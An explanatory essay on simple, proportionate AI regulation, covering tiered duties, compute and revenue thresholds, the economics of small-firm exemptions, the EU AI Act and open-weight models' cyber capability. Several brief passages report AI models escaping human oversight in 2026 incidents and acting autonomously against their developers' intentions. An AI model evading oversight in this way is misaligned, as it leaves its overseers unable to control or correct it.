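# Simple, Proportionate AI Regulation and Its Effects on Competition

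## What do advocates of simple and proportionate AI rules argue?

Advocates of simple, proportionate AI regulation want rules that developers can easily follow, that place the heaviest requirements on those who build the most dangerous systems, and that leave new firms room to compete. Governments, AI companies and investors have argued for versions of this approach since the early 2020s, often in nearly the same words but for quite different reasons.

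Much of the dispute concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example from 2026. According to the company's policy proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A developer trains such a model by using enormous amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, each called a FLOP. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about four quadrillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and ten thousand chips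 would need about a month.

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, called *open-weight models*, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A start-up might train its copy further on legal texts and sell the result to law firms.

In economics, a *fixed cost* stays about the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose a law requires a yearly safety report that costs $300,000 in staff time and legal fees. A developer with $3 million in revenue spends 10% of it on the report, while a developer with $3 billion spends 0.01%. If a new firm has to pay for the report before it has any customers, the report is also a *barrier to entry*, an obstacle that is harder for new firms to overcome than for established ones.

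Economists often use the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI) to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. The second market scores higher, even though both have four firms, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm.

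### Three claims that people run together

A call for "proportionate" AI rules usually bundles a claim about simplicity, a claim about risk and a claim about competition.

British ministers promised a "simple, clear, predictable and stable" system in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024) argues for "simplicity and focus" because complexity confuses people and makes a law's effects harder to predict. Advocates also argue that duties should be proportionate, rising with what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. (Lawyers also use "proportionality" for a stricter test, under which a duty must suit its aim, be no heavier than necessary and be in balance with its benefit.) On competition, they argue that rules should not shut new firms out.

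An AI law can be simple, proportionate to risk or helpful to new firms without being all three. A one-sentence law requiring every AI developer to hold a government licence would be simple, but it would put a student project under the same obligation as a frontier laboratory. A law that graded every use of AI by its danger could match duties closely to risk but run to hundreds of pages. Exempting all firms below a certain revenue would be simple and would help new firms, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

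The British government acknowledged one of these conflicts in its own paper. It wanted regulators to judge each use of AI in context, but conceded that this approach "offers less uniformity than a centralised approach". A start-up selling the same chatbot to hospitals and banks might have to satisfy two regulators with different interpretations of "fairness". The government proposed common principles and more coordination between regulators, which helps but seems unlikely to remove the problem.

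### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates rarely set out the whole case in order. Assembled from what they have written, it runs like this:

1. The gravest risks from AI come mainly from the most capable models.
2. Much of the cost of complying with rules is fixed.
3. Fixed costs deter new firms from entering a market and favour large ones.
4. Competition in AI is worth protecting.

Therefore, heavy duties should fall on the few developers of the most capable models, and light duties on the rest.

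Premise 1 is an empirical claim that contains a value judgement. The empirical part starts from the fact that the same skill can serve good and bad ends. A frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of California's frontier-model bill. In October 2024 Anthropic still judged that a frontier model gave a would-be weapon maker relatively little help beyond existing software and internet tools, though this was growing. The flaws that Mythos Preview found less than two years later are good evidence that, in cybersecurity at least, danger has grown along with capability.

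That evidence covers only frontier models, however, so it cannot show that the gravest risks come mainly from them. To know that weaker models are safe enough for light rules, somebody has to keep testing those models too, because a model a year behind the frontier may be able to do what alarmed people the year before. Which risks are "gravest" is a value judgement. Someone who worries most about software that unfairly rejects job applicants will find the worst risks in ordinary systems, which a count of training operations will not identify.

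Premise 2, that compliance costs are largely fixed, is an empirical claim that its advocates support mostly with testimony. Appenzeller, who sits in start-ups' board meetings for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, that would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm to produce an impact report. He is describing companies his own firm invests in, but his account is believable. How much of the cost is fixed still depends on the duty. A firm writes one safety policy however many customers it has, but its testing costs grow with each new model. A fixed cost can also be tiny. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a report for smaller frontier developers that covers such things as a contact route, a release date, supported languages and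 intended uses, which seven computer scientists could probably write in a day.

Premise 3, that fixed costs keep firms out, is also empirical. It doesn't follow from premise 2 alone, because a cost deters entry only if it is large enough to change a founder's decision. Ministers endorsed the worry in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Industry had warned them that incoherent regulation could drive a disproportionate number of smaller businesses out of the market, and the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. This was a warning from interested parties, not a measurement of how many firms had left.

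The 2022 paper gives a hypothetical example of a slightly different mechanism. A start-up has built a customer-service platform on a large language model and wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. It holds back because its leaders *assume* that compliance will be expensive. Uncertainty deters the firm as much as cost does, so a simple, clear rule might increase competition by bringing it into the market, even if compliance costs money.

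*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), by a16z's head of AI policy, lists the need for massive computing resources, scarce talent and infrastructure among the hurdles that start-ups already face. If training a model costs $100 million, a $300,000 report is unlikely to deter a firm from trying, but it might deter one adapting an open-weight model on a small budget.

Premise 4 is a value judgement, although people defend it with predictions. The white paper values small companies as sources of growth and jobs. Perault warns that consumers will have fewer products to choose from if only a few large firms can build models. Appenzeller says that start-ups became America's industrial leaders, and worries that without new ones a Chinese company may take the top spot. Somebody who thought that three developers were much easier to supervise than thirty could accept all these benefits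 and still think that easier supervision matters more.

The conclusion also depends on a judgement that advocates seldom state, about how much danger from the lightly regulated majority of developers a society should accept in exchange for more competition. Other policies besides tiers fit premises 2 to 4, since cheaper rules for everyone or public help with compliance would also lower the barrier. Premise 1 is what justifies treating the developers of the most capable models differently.

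### Shared words, different aims

To encourage growth, the British government asked regulators in 2022 to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to try guidance or voluntary measures first. The 2023 white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a route to redress. It proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new statute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology feared that "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" would hold back innovation, though it expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles.

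Ministers also wanted duties to be proportionate to the risks of how AI is used, and planned to regulate those uses rather than the technology itself. They argued that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop should face different rules from a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. They also pointed out that even within critical infrastructure, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk.

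Anthropic, which wants governments to prevent catastrophes, argued in 2024 that it makes more sense to regulate the underlying model than its uses. A consumer chatbot is a fully general product, the company said, so nobody can list its uses in advance. The underlying model is also easier to track, because building one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules that would bind only the largest developers. The company gave example cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and invited start-ups to suggest others. A covered developer would publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and of harm from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions.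 It would certify its own compliance and publish its test results when it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

Anthropic says that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. The 2025 proposal would therefore have placed fairly light duties on a few firms and none on the others, which is milder than the conclusion of the four-premise argument. The company's 2026 proposal matches that conclusion much more closely and shows that proportionate rules can be severe. Anthropic now considers transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and wants independent evaluation, mandatory security programmes and legal authority for the government to block dangerous releases. These rules would still apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1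 billion in AI research spending.

Start-up advocates want small firms to be able to challenge large ones. Matt Perault told Lawfare that the aim is a level playing field, with no special favours for what a16z calls "Little Tech". a16z invests in these companies, so its statements are useful for describing the start-up position but are poor evidence that the position is right. The firm enthusiastically accepts premises 2, 3 and 4. It does not accept that capable models justify duties on their developers, and it objected to requirements "based on speculative fear" in its recommendations for a national AI plan.

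A serious objection to tiered rules is that exempting developers outside the frontier protects small firms only until they reach it. Appenzeller says that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train what some people would call a frontier model. If duties rise with capability, such a team would face heavier duties, which conflicts with the aim of not shutting out competitors. A revenue threshold would exempt the team for a while, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute the claim that such exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens.

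### The main opposing views

Some critics hold that rules should bind every developer of a dangerous system, whatever its size. Castro (2023), writing from a position friendly to industry, argues in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* that all firms should meet an obligation if it is necessary to protect consumers, and that if small firms cannot bear the burden, legislators should reduce it for everyone. This is a strong argument against exemptions by size. It is weaker against tiers in general, because expensive tests may be worth the money for a model that could help design a pathogen but pointless for a spelling checker, whoever makes them.

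People on the other side of the debate, who worry about catastrophe, reach the same view. In November 2026 British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. California's legislators had already considered a version of this problem in a July 2025 draft of SB 53. The draft required the state's attorney general to report to the legislature if he found that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, but he could not bring those developers under the law without a further vote. The drafters evidently thought premise 1 might be false, but still wanted to spare small firms until somebody showed that it was.

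A second objection is that governments should enforce existing laws instead of writing AI-specific rules. Castro points out that anti-discrimination law covers an employer whether a person or a computer picks the candidates. Perault compares AI to a hammer, saying the law punishes whoever hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how manufacturers make them. This argument is persuasive for fraud or discrimination, but less so for a disaster that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes afterwards and no company could pay for the damage.

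Existing law isn't necessarily simple, either. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport found that how far older British laws applied to AI was often a matter of interpretation, which is hardest on small businesses without legal support. According to the white paper, industry said the absence of AI rules across sectors was also creating uncertainty.

Britain has since moved some way from its original position. In September 2026, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published that October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The MPs on the committee want the government to act. They found that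 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that its AI Security Institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to new models. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Another group of critics thinks that keeping the burden light is the wrong priority. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account of a bill that US senators were drafting in September 2026. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by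 the government, and for compulsory independent audits. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and companies' failure to be fully open about them.

The signatories wrote about "advanced AI" throughout and did not ask for heavy duties on small firms, so their position is compatible with tiered rules. One of them, the Secure AI Project, had sponsored SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "very light-touch". The signatories object to the idea that a developer should write its own safety rules and the state should only check that it published them.

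The signatories do disagree with advocates of simplicity over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. They want Congress to set a minimum and leave states free to add to it. A start-up selling nationwide could then face many sets of rules, and Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that such a patchwork favours wealthy companies. A single federal law would be simpler, but the signatories expect it to be weaker than the state laws it replaced. Anthropic has taken a position between the two. It says Congress should override state laws on frontier safety only if it passes something at least as strong as the company's own 2026 proposal, and should leave matters such as child safety to the states.

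## Should duties follow the danger of a model or the size of its developer?

Legislators can make duties proportionate to what a model can do, what people use it for, or what its developer can afford. They have to choose among these unless the most dangerous models belong to the richest companies, as advocates of tiered rules often assume. In that case, legislators can be vague about the basis for a duty, because a law aimed at dangerous models and a law aimed at rich companies would bind the same few firms.

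### Cases that pull the meanings apart

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Suppose three friends download GLM-5.2, train it further on hacking exercises and offer it to companies that want to find weaknesses in their own security. A law with a revenue threshold would not cover them, because they have almost no revenue, even though their model is about as good at breaking into computers as one a leading laboratory released that winter.

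A company with $100 billion in revenue might add a small model to its photo app to straighten crooked pictures. The company could pay for any amount of testing, but there would be almost nothing to test. If duties followed the size of the developer, it would still have to write a catastrophic-risk report for the model.

A regulator who looked only at a developer's revenue or a model's capability would miss the harm that a small firm can do with a weak model. For example, a firm of eight people might sell software that ranks job applicants, using a cheap model that nobody could use to attack a power station. If the software marks down everyone with a gap in their work history, thousands of parents may lose interviews without learning why. The EU AI Act treats hiring software as a *high-risk system*, one whose errors can harm people's health, safety or basic rights.

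A model's capability is the natural basis for a duty when the danger lies in what a stranger might do with the model, but its use is a better basis when the danger arises in a particular setting, such as hiring. A developer's ability to pay is not a measure of the harm its model could do. A lack of money may be a good reason to make a duty cheaper for a developer, or to have taxpayers cover part of the cost, but it doesn't show that the duty is unnecessary.

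### How European law weighs a burden

Under EU law, a measure must pass a three-part test to count as proportionate. It must be *suitable*, meaning it serves a legitimate aim with at least some minimum effectiveness. It must be *necessary*, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be *balanced*, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. For example, requiring a year-long test might be suitable and necessary because nothing else would detect some minor fault in a model, but still fail on balance because the fault matters so little.

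Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the serious risks their models pose, but regulators must still decide how much testing to demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the legal test of proportionality into a procedure for making that decision. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which supervises these providers, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

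They judge a test by how much it reveals about the risk. A good test is realistic, so a hacking test should include the messy systems and missing information that real attackers face. It is sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It is also specific to the risk and meets the ordinary standards of measurement.

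To decide whether a test is necessary, the regulator compares it with other tests. The burden of each includes money, computing and staff time, but also intrusion, such as having to open sensitive parts of a model to outsiders. If another test reveals at least as much with less burden, the regulator should drop the more burdensome one. The remaining tests range from light and crude to burdensome and informative, and the regulator can learn more only by imposing a heavier burden. Economists call such a range a Pareto frontier. In the balancing step, the regulator chooses a test from this range.

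Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who uses AI to find unknown flaws in publicly available code. They compare three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval plants flaws in code and shows the model which segments contain them. It is cheap to set up and run.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but the tester has to set up and coordinate several systems.
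- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and gives firmer statistics. It appears to be the most expensive.

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all pass the necessity step, because each can reveal things that the cheaper tests can't. A regulator might therefore begin with HonestCyberEval. If a model cannot exploit a flaw that has been pointed out to it, it is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, and testing can stop. If it succeeds, that is only a weak sign of danger, because the task was artificially easy. The regulator then moves on to BountyBench and perhaps to CyberGym. Stopping early saves money, but it relies on testers drawing out the model's best performance in the first round, since a badly run test could let a dangerous model through.

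The developer's size matters only at the balancing step. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden "relative to the size and capacity of the affected provider", and also consider how far the developer caused its own constraints. For example, if a company chose a launch date that left only one week for testing, its objection that a two-week test is disruptive would carry little weight. A small developer might therefore get a less burdensome test than a large one, but it would still have to find out whether its model was dangerous. If early results were worrying, its size would count for less, because the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to testing until there is adequate confidence about the risk.

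Giving a model's danger more weight than its developer's size seems right, but it makes duties harder to predict. Mougan and colleagues concede that the final choice needs a "normative judgment", so two regulators could follow the same steps and require different tests. A start-up could not know in advance how demanding its tests would be.

### Why economists would exempt small firms

One economic argument for exempting small firms is that regulating them can cost society more than it gains. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modeled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. They showed that when larger firms can comply at a lower cost per unit, lighter rules for small firms may be *Pareto-superior* under certain circumstances, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses.

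The law professor Steven Bradford later gave a simpler version in *Does Size Matter?*. He starts by observing that part of a regulation's cost is fixed, while its benefit usually grows with the amount of activity it covers. For example, a minimum wage does more good at a firm with a thousand workers than at one with five.

Suppose a duty produces a benefit *b* for each unit a firm sells, and costs a fixed amount *F* plus *v* per unit. For a firm selling *q* units, the duty is worth having only if the benefit, *bq*, exceeds the cost, *F + vq*, which happens when *q* is greater than *F/(b − v)*. (If *v* is larger than *b*, the duty is not worth having for a firm of any size.) In a hypothetical case with a benefit of $3 a unit, a cost of $1 a unit and a fixed cost of $1 million, the break-even point is $1 million divided by $2, or 500,000 units.

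| Units sold | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.3 million | $1.1 million | loss of $0.8 million |
| 500,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | zero |
| 2,000,000 | $6 million | $3 million | gain of $3 million |

According to Bradford, the legal scholar Richard Pierce objects that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Bradford replies that this shrinks the exemption but doesn't eliminate it. If the duty prevented $5 of harm per unit instead of $3, the break-even point would fall to 250,000 units. A firm that sells almost nothing would still be exempt, because it does almost no harm but would have to pay the fixed cost to comply.

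Bradford is more doubtful about exemptions in practice. The regulator has to police the exemption as well as the rule, and firms have to work out whether they qualify. If that work cost $200,000 for each exempt firm in the example above, exemptions would make sense only below 400,000 units. Firms may also stay small to keep the exemption. *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, found that tiers can raise the net benefit of regulation but can also discourage small firms from growing. If the firm in the example makes a profit of $2 a unit before regulation, it earns about $1 million just below the threshold. Once it crosses the threshold, the duty costs it $1.5 million and it loses money. It would have to grow to 2 million units to earn as much as it did when exempt.

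Harmful activity can also move to exempt firms. Kaplow (2019) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm partly for this reason. In AI, a large company might leave its riskiest product to a small, exempt partner.

Advocates of competition should be careful about borrowing Bradford's argument, because Bradford does not treat saving small firms as a goal in itself. Suppose a regulation would cost each of five identical firms 100 and produce a benefit of 90 per firm. If the firms must stay separate, all five should be exempt. But suppose they could merge for 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350 while producing a benefit of 450. Regulating them and letting them merge would then cost 400 in total, leaving society 50 better off. Bradford does count lost competition as a cost of such a merger. Someone who thinks that having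 four fewer AI developers is a loss of more than 50 would still want the exemption, but their reason would be the value of competition (premise 4 in the case for tiers) rather than the arithmetic of fixed costs.

Bradford recommends measuring size by whatever makes the benefits of regulation grow, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tonnes discharged for a pollution rule. For hiring software, that would probably be the number of applicants it ranks, rather than the developer's revenue or staff. The firm of eight people might rank two million applicants a year, which would make it a large firm for this purpose.

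### When harm does not grow with sales

Bradford's conclusion depends on the assumption that regulating a firm of zero size has no benefit. That is reasonable for rules on wages and smoke, but not for rules on a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe, since one copy in the wrong hands may be enough.

In another invented example, a duty reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is $10 billion × 0.001 = $10 million, whatever the developer's revenue. If the duty costs $1 million, it is worth imposing even on a firm with no sales, so there is no break-even size.

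Threatening to punish small firms after they cause harm is a poor substitute for regulating them beforehand. Kaplow (2013) noted in an earlier draft that fines and liability may work less well against small firms. A company with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, however much damage it does, so it has too little reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster.

The result of the catastrophe example depends on the 0.1 percentage points, though, and nobody knows how to measure that reduction. A duty that costs $1 million breaks even if it reduces the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. If the true reduction is one in a million, the duty is worth only $10,000, far less than it costs. For a spelling checker the reduction is zero, so the ordinary exemption argument applies again.

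How much a safeguard reduces risk also depends on other developers. Suppose five companies publish equally dangerous open-weight models. Safeguards on one model would achieve very little, because an attacker could download one of the other four, but safeguards on all five might achieve a lot. A small exempt developer or a foreign one can therefore undo much of the benefit of the covered developers' safeguards. So a duty to add safeguards should either cover nearly every developer whose models exceed a given level of danger or come with some other way of dealing with those it leaves out.

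None of this justifies basing duties on company size, at least for catastrophic risks, but it does suggest that Bradford's method can work if the horizontal axis shows danger instead of sales. Developers of models below some level of danger would be exempt because the duty would cost more than it was worth.

### How quickly dangerous capability spreads

Evidence from 2026 indicates that the leading companies have a head start of several months. If large companies instead remained the only ones with the most dangerous models, it would matter little in practice whether duties followed danger or size.

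*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

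Estimates for general ability are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months, although Mozilla campaigns for open models and has an interest in making them look good. These figures come from different tests and can't establish a steady trend, but nearly all of them are between roughly three and seven months.

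The figures show that a small firm, or a single person, can soon obtain and modify a model nearly as capable as the best. The three friends with their hacking model are therefore a realistic case, even though they could never have afforded to train GLM-5.2 themselves. It doesn't follow that small firms now train models almost as good as those of large ones, since Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world.

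A model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI was less critical, calling the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Even good safeguards would offer limited protection, because people who download the model can remove them.

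Attackers are already using such models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs, originally designed for authorised security tests, that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a developer's own servers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

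This is good evidence that regulators need to watch more than the largest developers, but weaker evidence that open models pose a catastrophic danger. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least for now. Attackers use resellers too, so requiring large developers to control access to their models still serves a purpose. Martin doesn't report how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resold access.

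More serious abilities may follow the same route. On 1 December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress at the frontier had changed the risks for all organisations. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, which had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, anybody may be able to download a comparable model by around the middle of 2027.

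So premise 1 in the case for tiers, that the gravest risks come mainly from the most capable models, is more accurate about where dangers first appear than about where they stay. Strict duties on frontier developers can reveal a new danger early and allow some time to respond, but they can't keep the danger inside a few companies.

### Covering the developers below the top tier

One way to cover smaller developers is to give everyone a light set of duties and save the heavy ones for dangerous models. This is consistent with the exemption formula, since a duty that has a fixed cost of $2,000 and produces 50 cents more benefit than cost on each unit is worth imposing on any firm that sells more than 4,000 units. The light duties could include providing a contact for reporting problems, giving prompt notice of serious incidents and, for anyone publishing a fairly capable model, running a cheap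 screening test like HonestCyberEval.

Bradford would still expect some developers, such as a student who adapts a model for a class project, to be too small even for the lowest tier. A baseline also depends on honest reporting, but a developer who intends harm will not file a report, and one in another country may not have to.

Another answer is to base the heavier duties on a model's capability, whoever develops it. A small team whose model reached the capability threshold in a screening test would then have to run more demanding tests, while a large company with a harmless tool would not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments choose them to suit the policy's aim and replace the measure itself when it stops working. Capability is harder to measure than revenue, but it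 is more closely related to the danger that a law against catastrophes is meant to control.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) accepts part of this argument. Its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt a small company with a highly dangerous model. But Anthropic thinks the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and says that a capability threshold may make sense "over time". Since open models are only months behind the leading ones, governments seem to have little reason to wait long before adopting one.

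A capability threshold has its own problems, whether it stays fixed or rises with the frontier. If it stays at a fixed level of danger, more developers will cross it every year as training gets cheaper, and the law will no longer apply only to a few large companies. If it rises with the frontier, the number of covered developers stays small, but models that needed strict safeguards last year can be released this year with none. Advocates who promise that strict rules will only ever affect a handful of companies are implicitly choosing a rising threshold, and they should explain why models that were dangerous enough to regulate last year no longer need safeguards.

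The other difficulty is that the heavier tests may be too expensive for a small team. The state could use the model's danger to decide which tests are needed and the developer's size to decide who pays for them. Government bodies already do some of this testing. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 only 22 days after the model came out, but even that is too late for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Public testers would have to see such a model before release, which requires a baseline duty to notify them.

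Governments can also prepare for attacks without knowing which model the attacker will use. The second half of Anthropic's framework consists of defences that would help "wherever the capability originates". Against hacking, it proposes paying for security engineers at water utilities, hospitals and school districts that can't afford their own, and helping national agencies handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each within a week. Against biological attack, it proposes that companies selling synthetic DNA check both the orders and the customers, and that governments stockpile respirators for essential workers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in having the public pay for defences against dangers that its own industry helps create, but many of these defences would also be useful against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics.

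Public defences work well alongside strict duties at the frontier. If a leading developer's tests show that its new model can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders have perhaps half a year to fix such flaws before an open model can find them too. Once they have, the capability is less dangerous, which justifies raising the threshold for heavy duties. AI also helps with the repairs. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains software at the core of many of the world's computers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation at that point, three weeks before the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

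Half a year is enough to patch much software but not to build a vaccine factory or a national system for detecting new pathogens. Anthropic says that the most important defences take years to build. A biological agent can also spread from person to person after a single release, so a defence that stops most attacks may not be enough. Anthropic admits that plans for public defence against models that escape their developers' control are much less mature. The case for regulating small developers directly, before they release a model, is therefore stronger for biology and loss of control than for the kind of hacking the NCSC has seen so far.

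## How do the laws in force sort developers into tiers?

The European Union sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and has a separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois sort developers by training compute and then by revenue. Britain has no tiers in statute.

Not all of these rules apply yet. As of December 2026, California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's heaviest duties begin in 2028, and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

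### How Europe sorts AI by use

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of an ordinary image generator breaks this ban if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. The bans apply equally to companies of all sizes, including those with only two people.

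High-risk systems are the tier below the bans. Some are high-risk because of their field, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) gives employment, healthcare and education as examples. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. It must also certify that the system complies before selling it. For most of the listed fields the provider can do this itself, and only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

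A lighter set of transparency duties requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, pictures or sound to mark the output as artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. Generators already on sale by then had until 2 December to add the marking.

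Everything else, including spam filters and spelling checkers, carries almost no duties. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The same model can fall into different tiers depending on its use. A shop's chatbot is subject only to transparency duties, but a firm that uses the same model to rank job applicants has built a high-risk system. A provider can avoid the high-risk tier if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as most software for ranking applicants does.

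### Europe's tier for the most capable models

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, however customers use the models. These duties include documenting the model, giving information to firms that build on it and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

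A model can enter this top tier in two ways under Article 51 of the Act. It may have "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable tests, or the European Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider can argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the top tier. It could do so, for example, if a company got frontier performance from 10²⁴ FLOP by using *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

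The presumption doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, so Europe's top tier tracks danger, as estimated by compute, more closely than the American laws do. Compute may or may not be a good estimate of danger. The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes it out of date.

### Relief for smaller firms in Europe

The AI Act has always contained some help for small and medium-sized enterprises, which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in assets. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended much of this help to "small mid-caps", which are firms that exceed those limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. Legislators worried that firms outgrowing the smaller category would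 suddenly face the rules for large companies.

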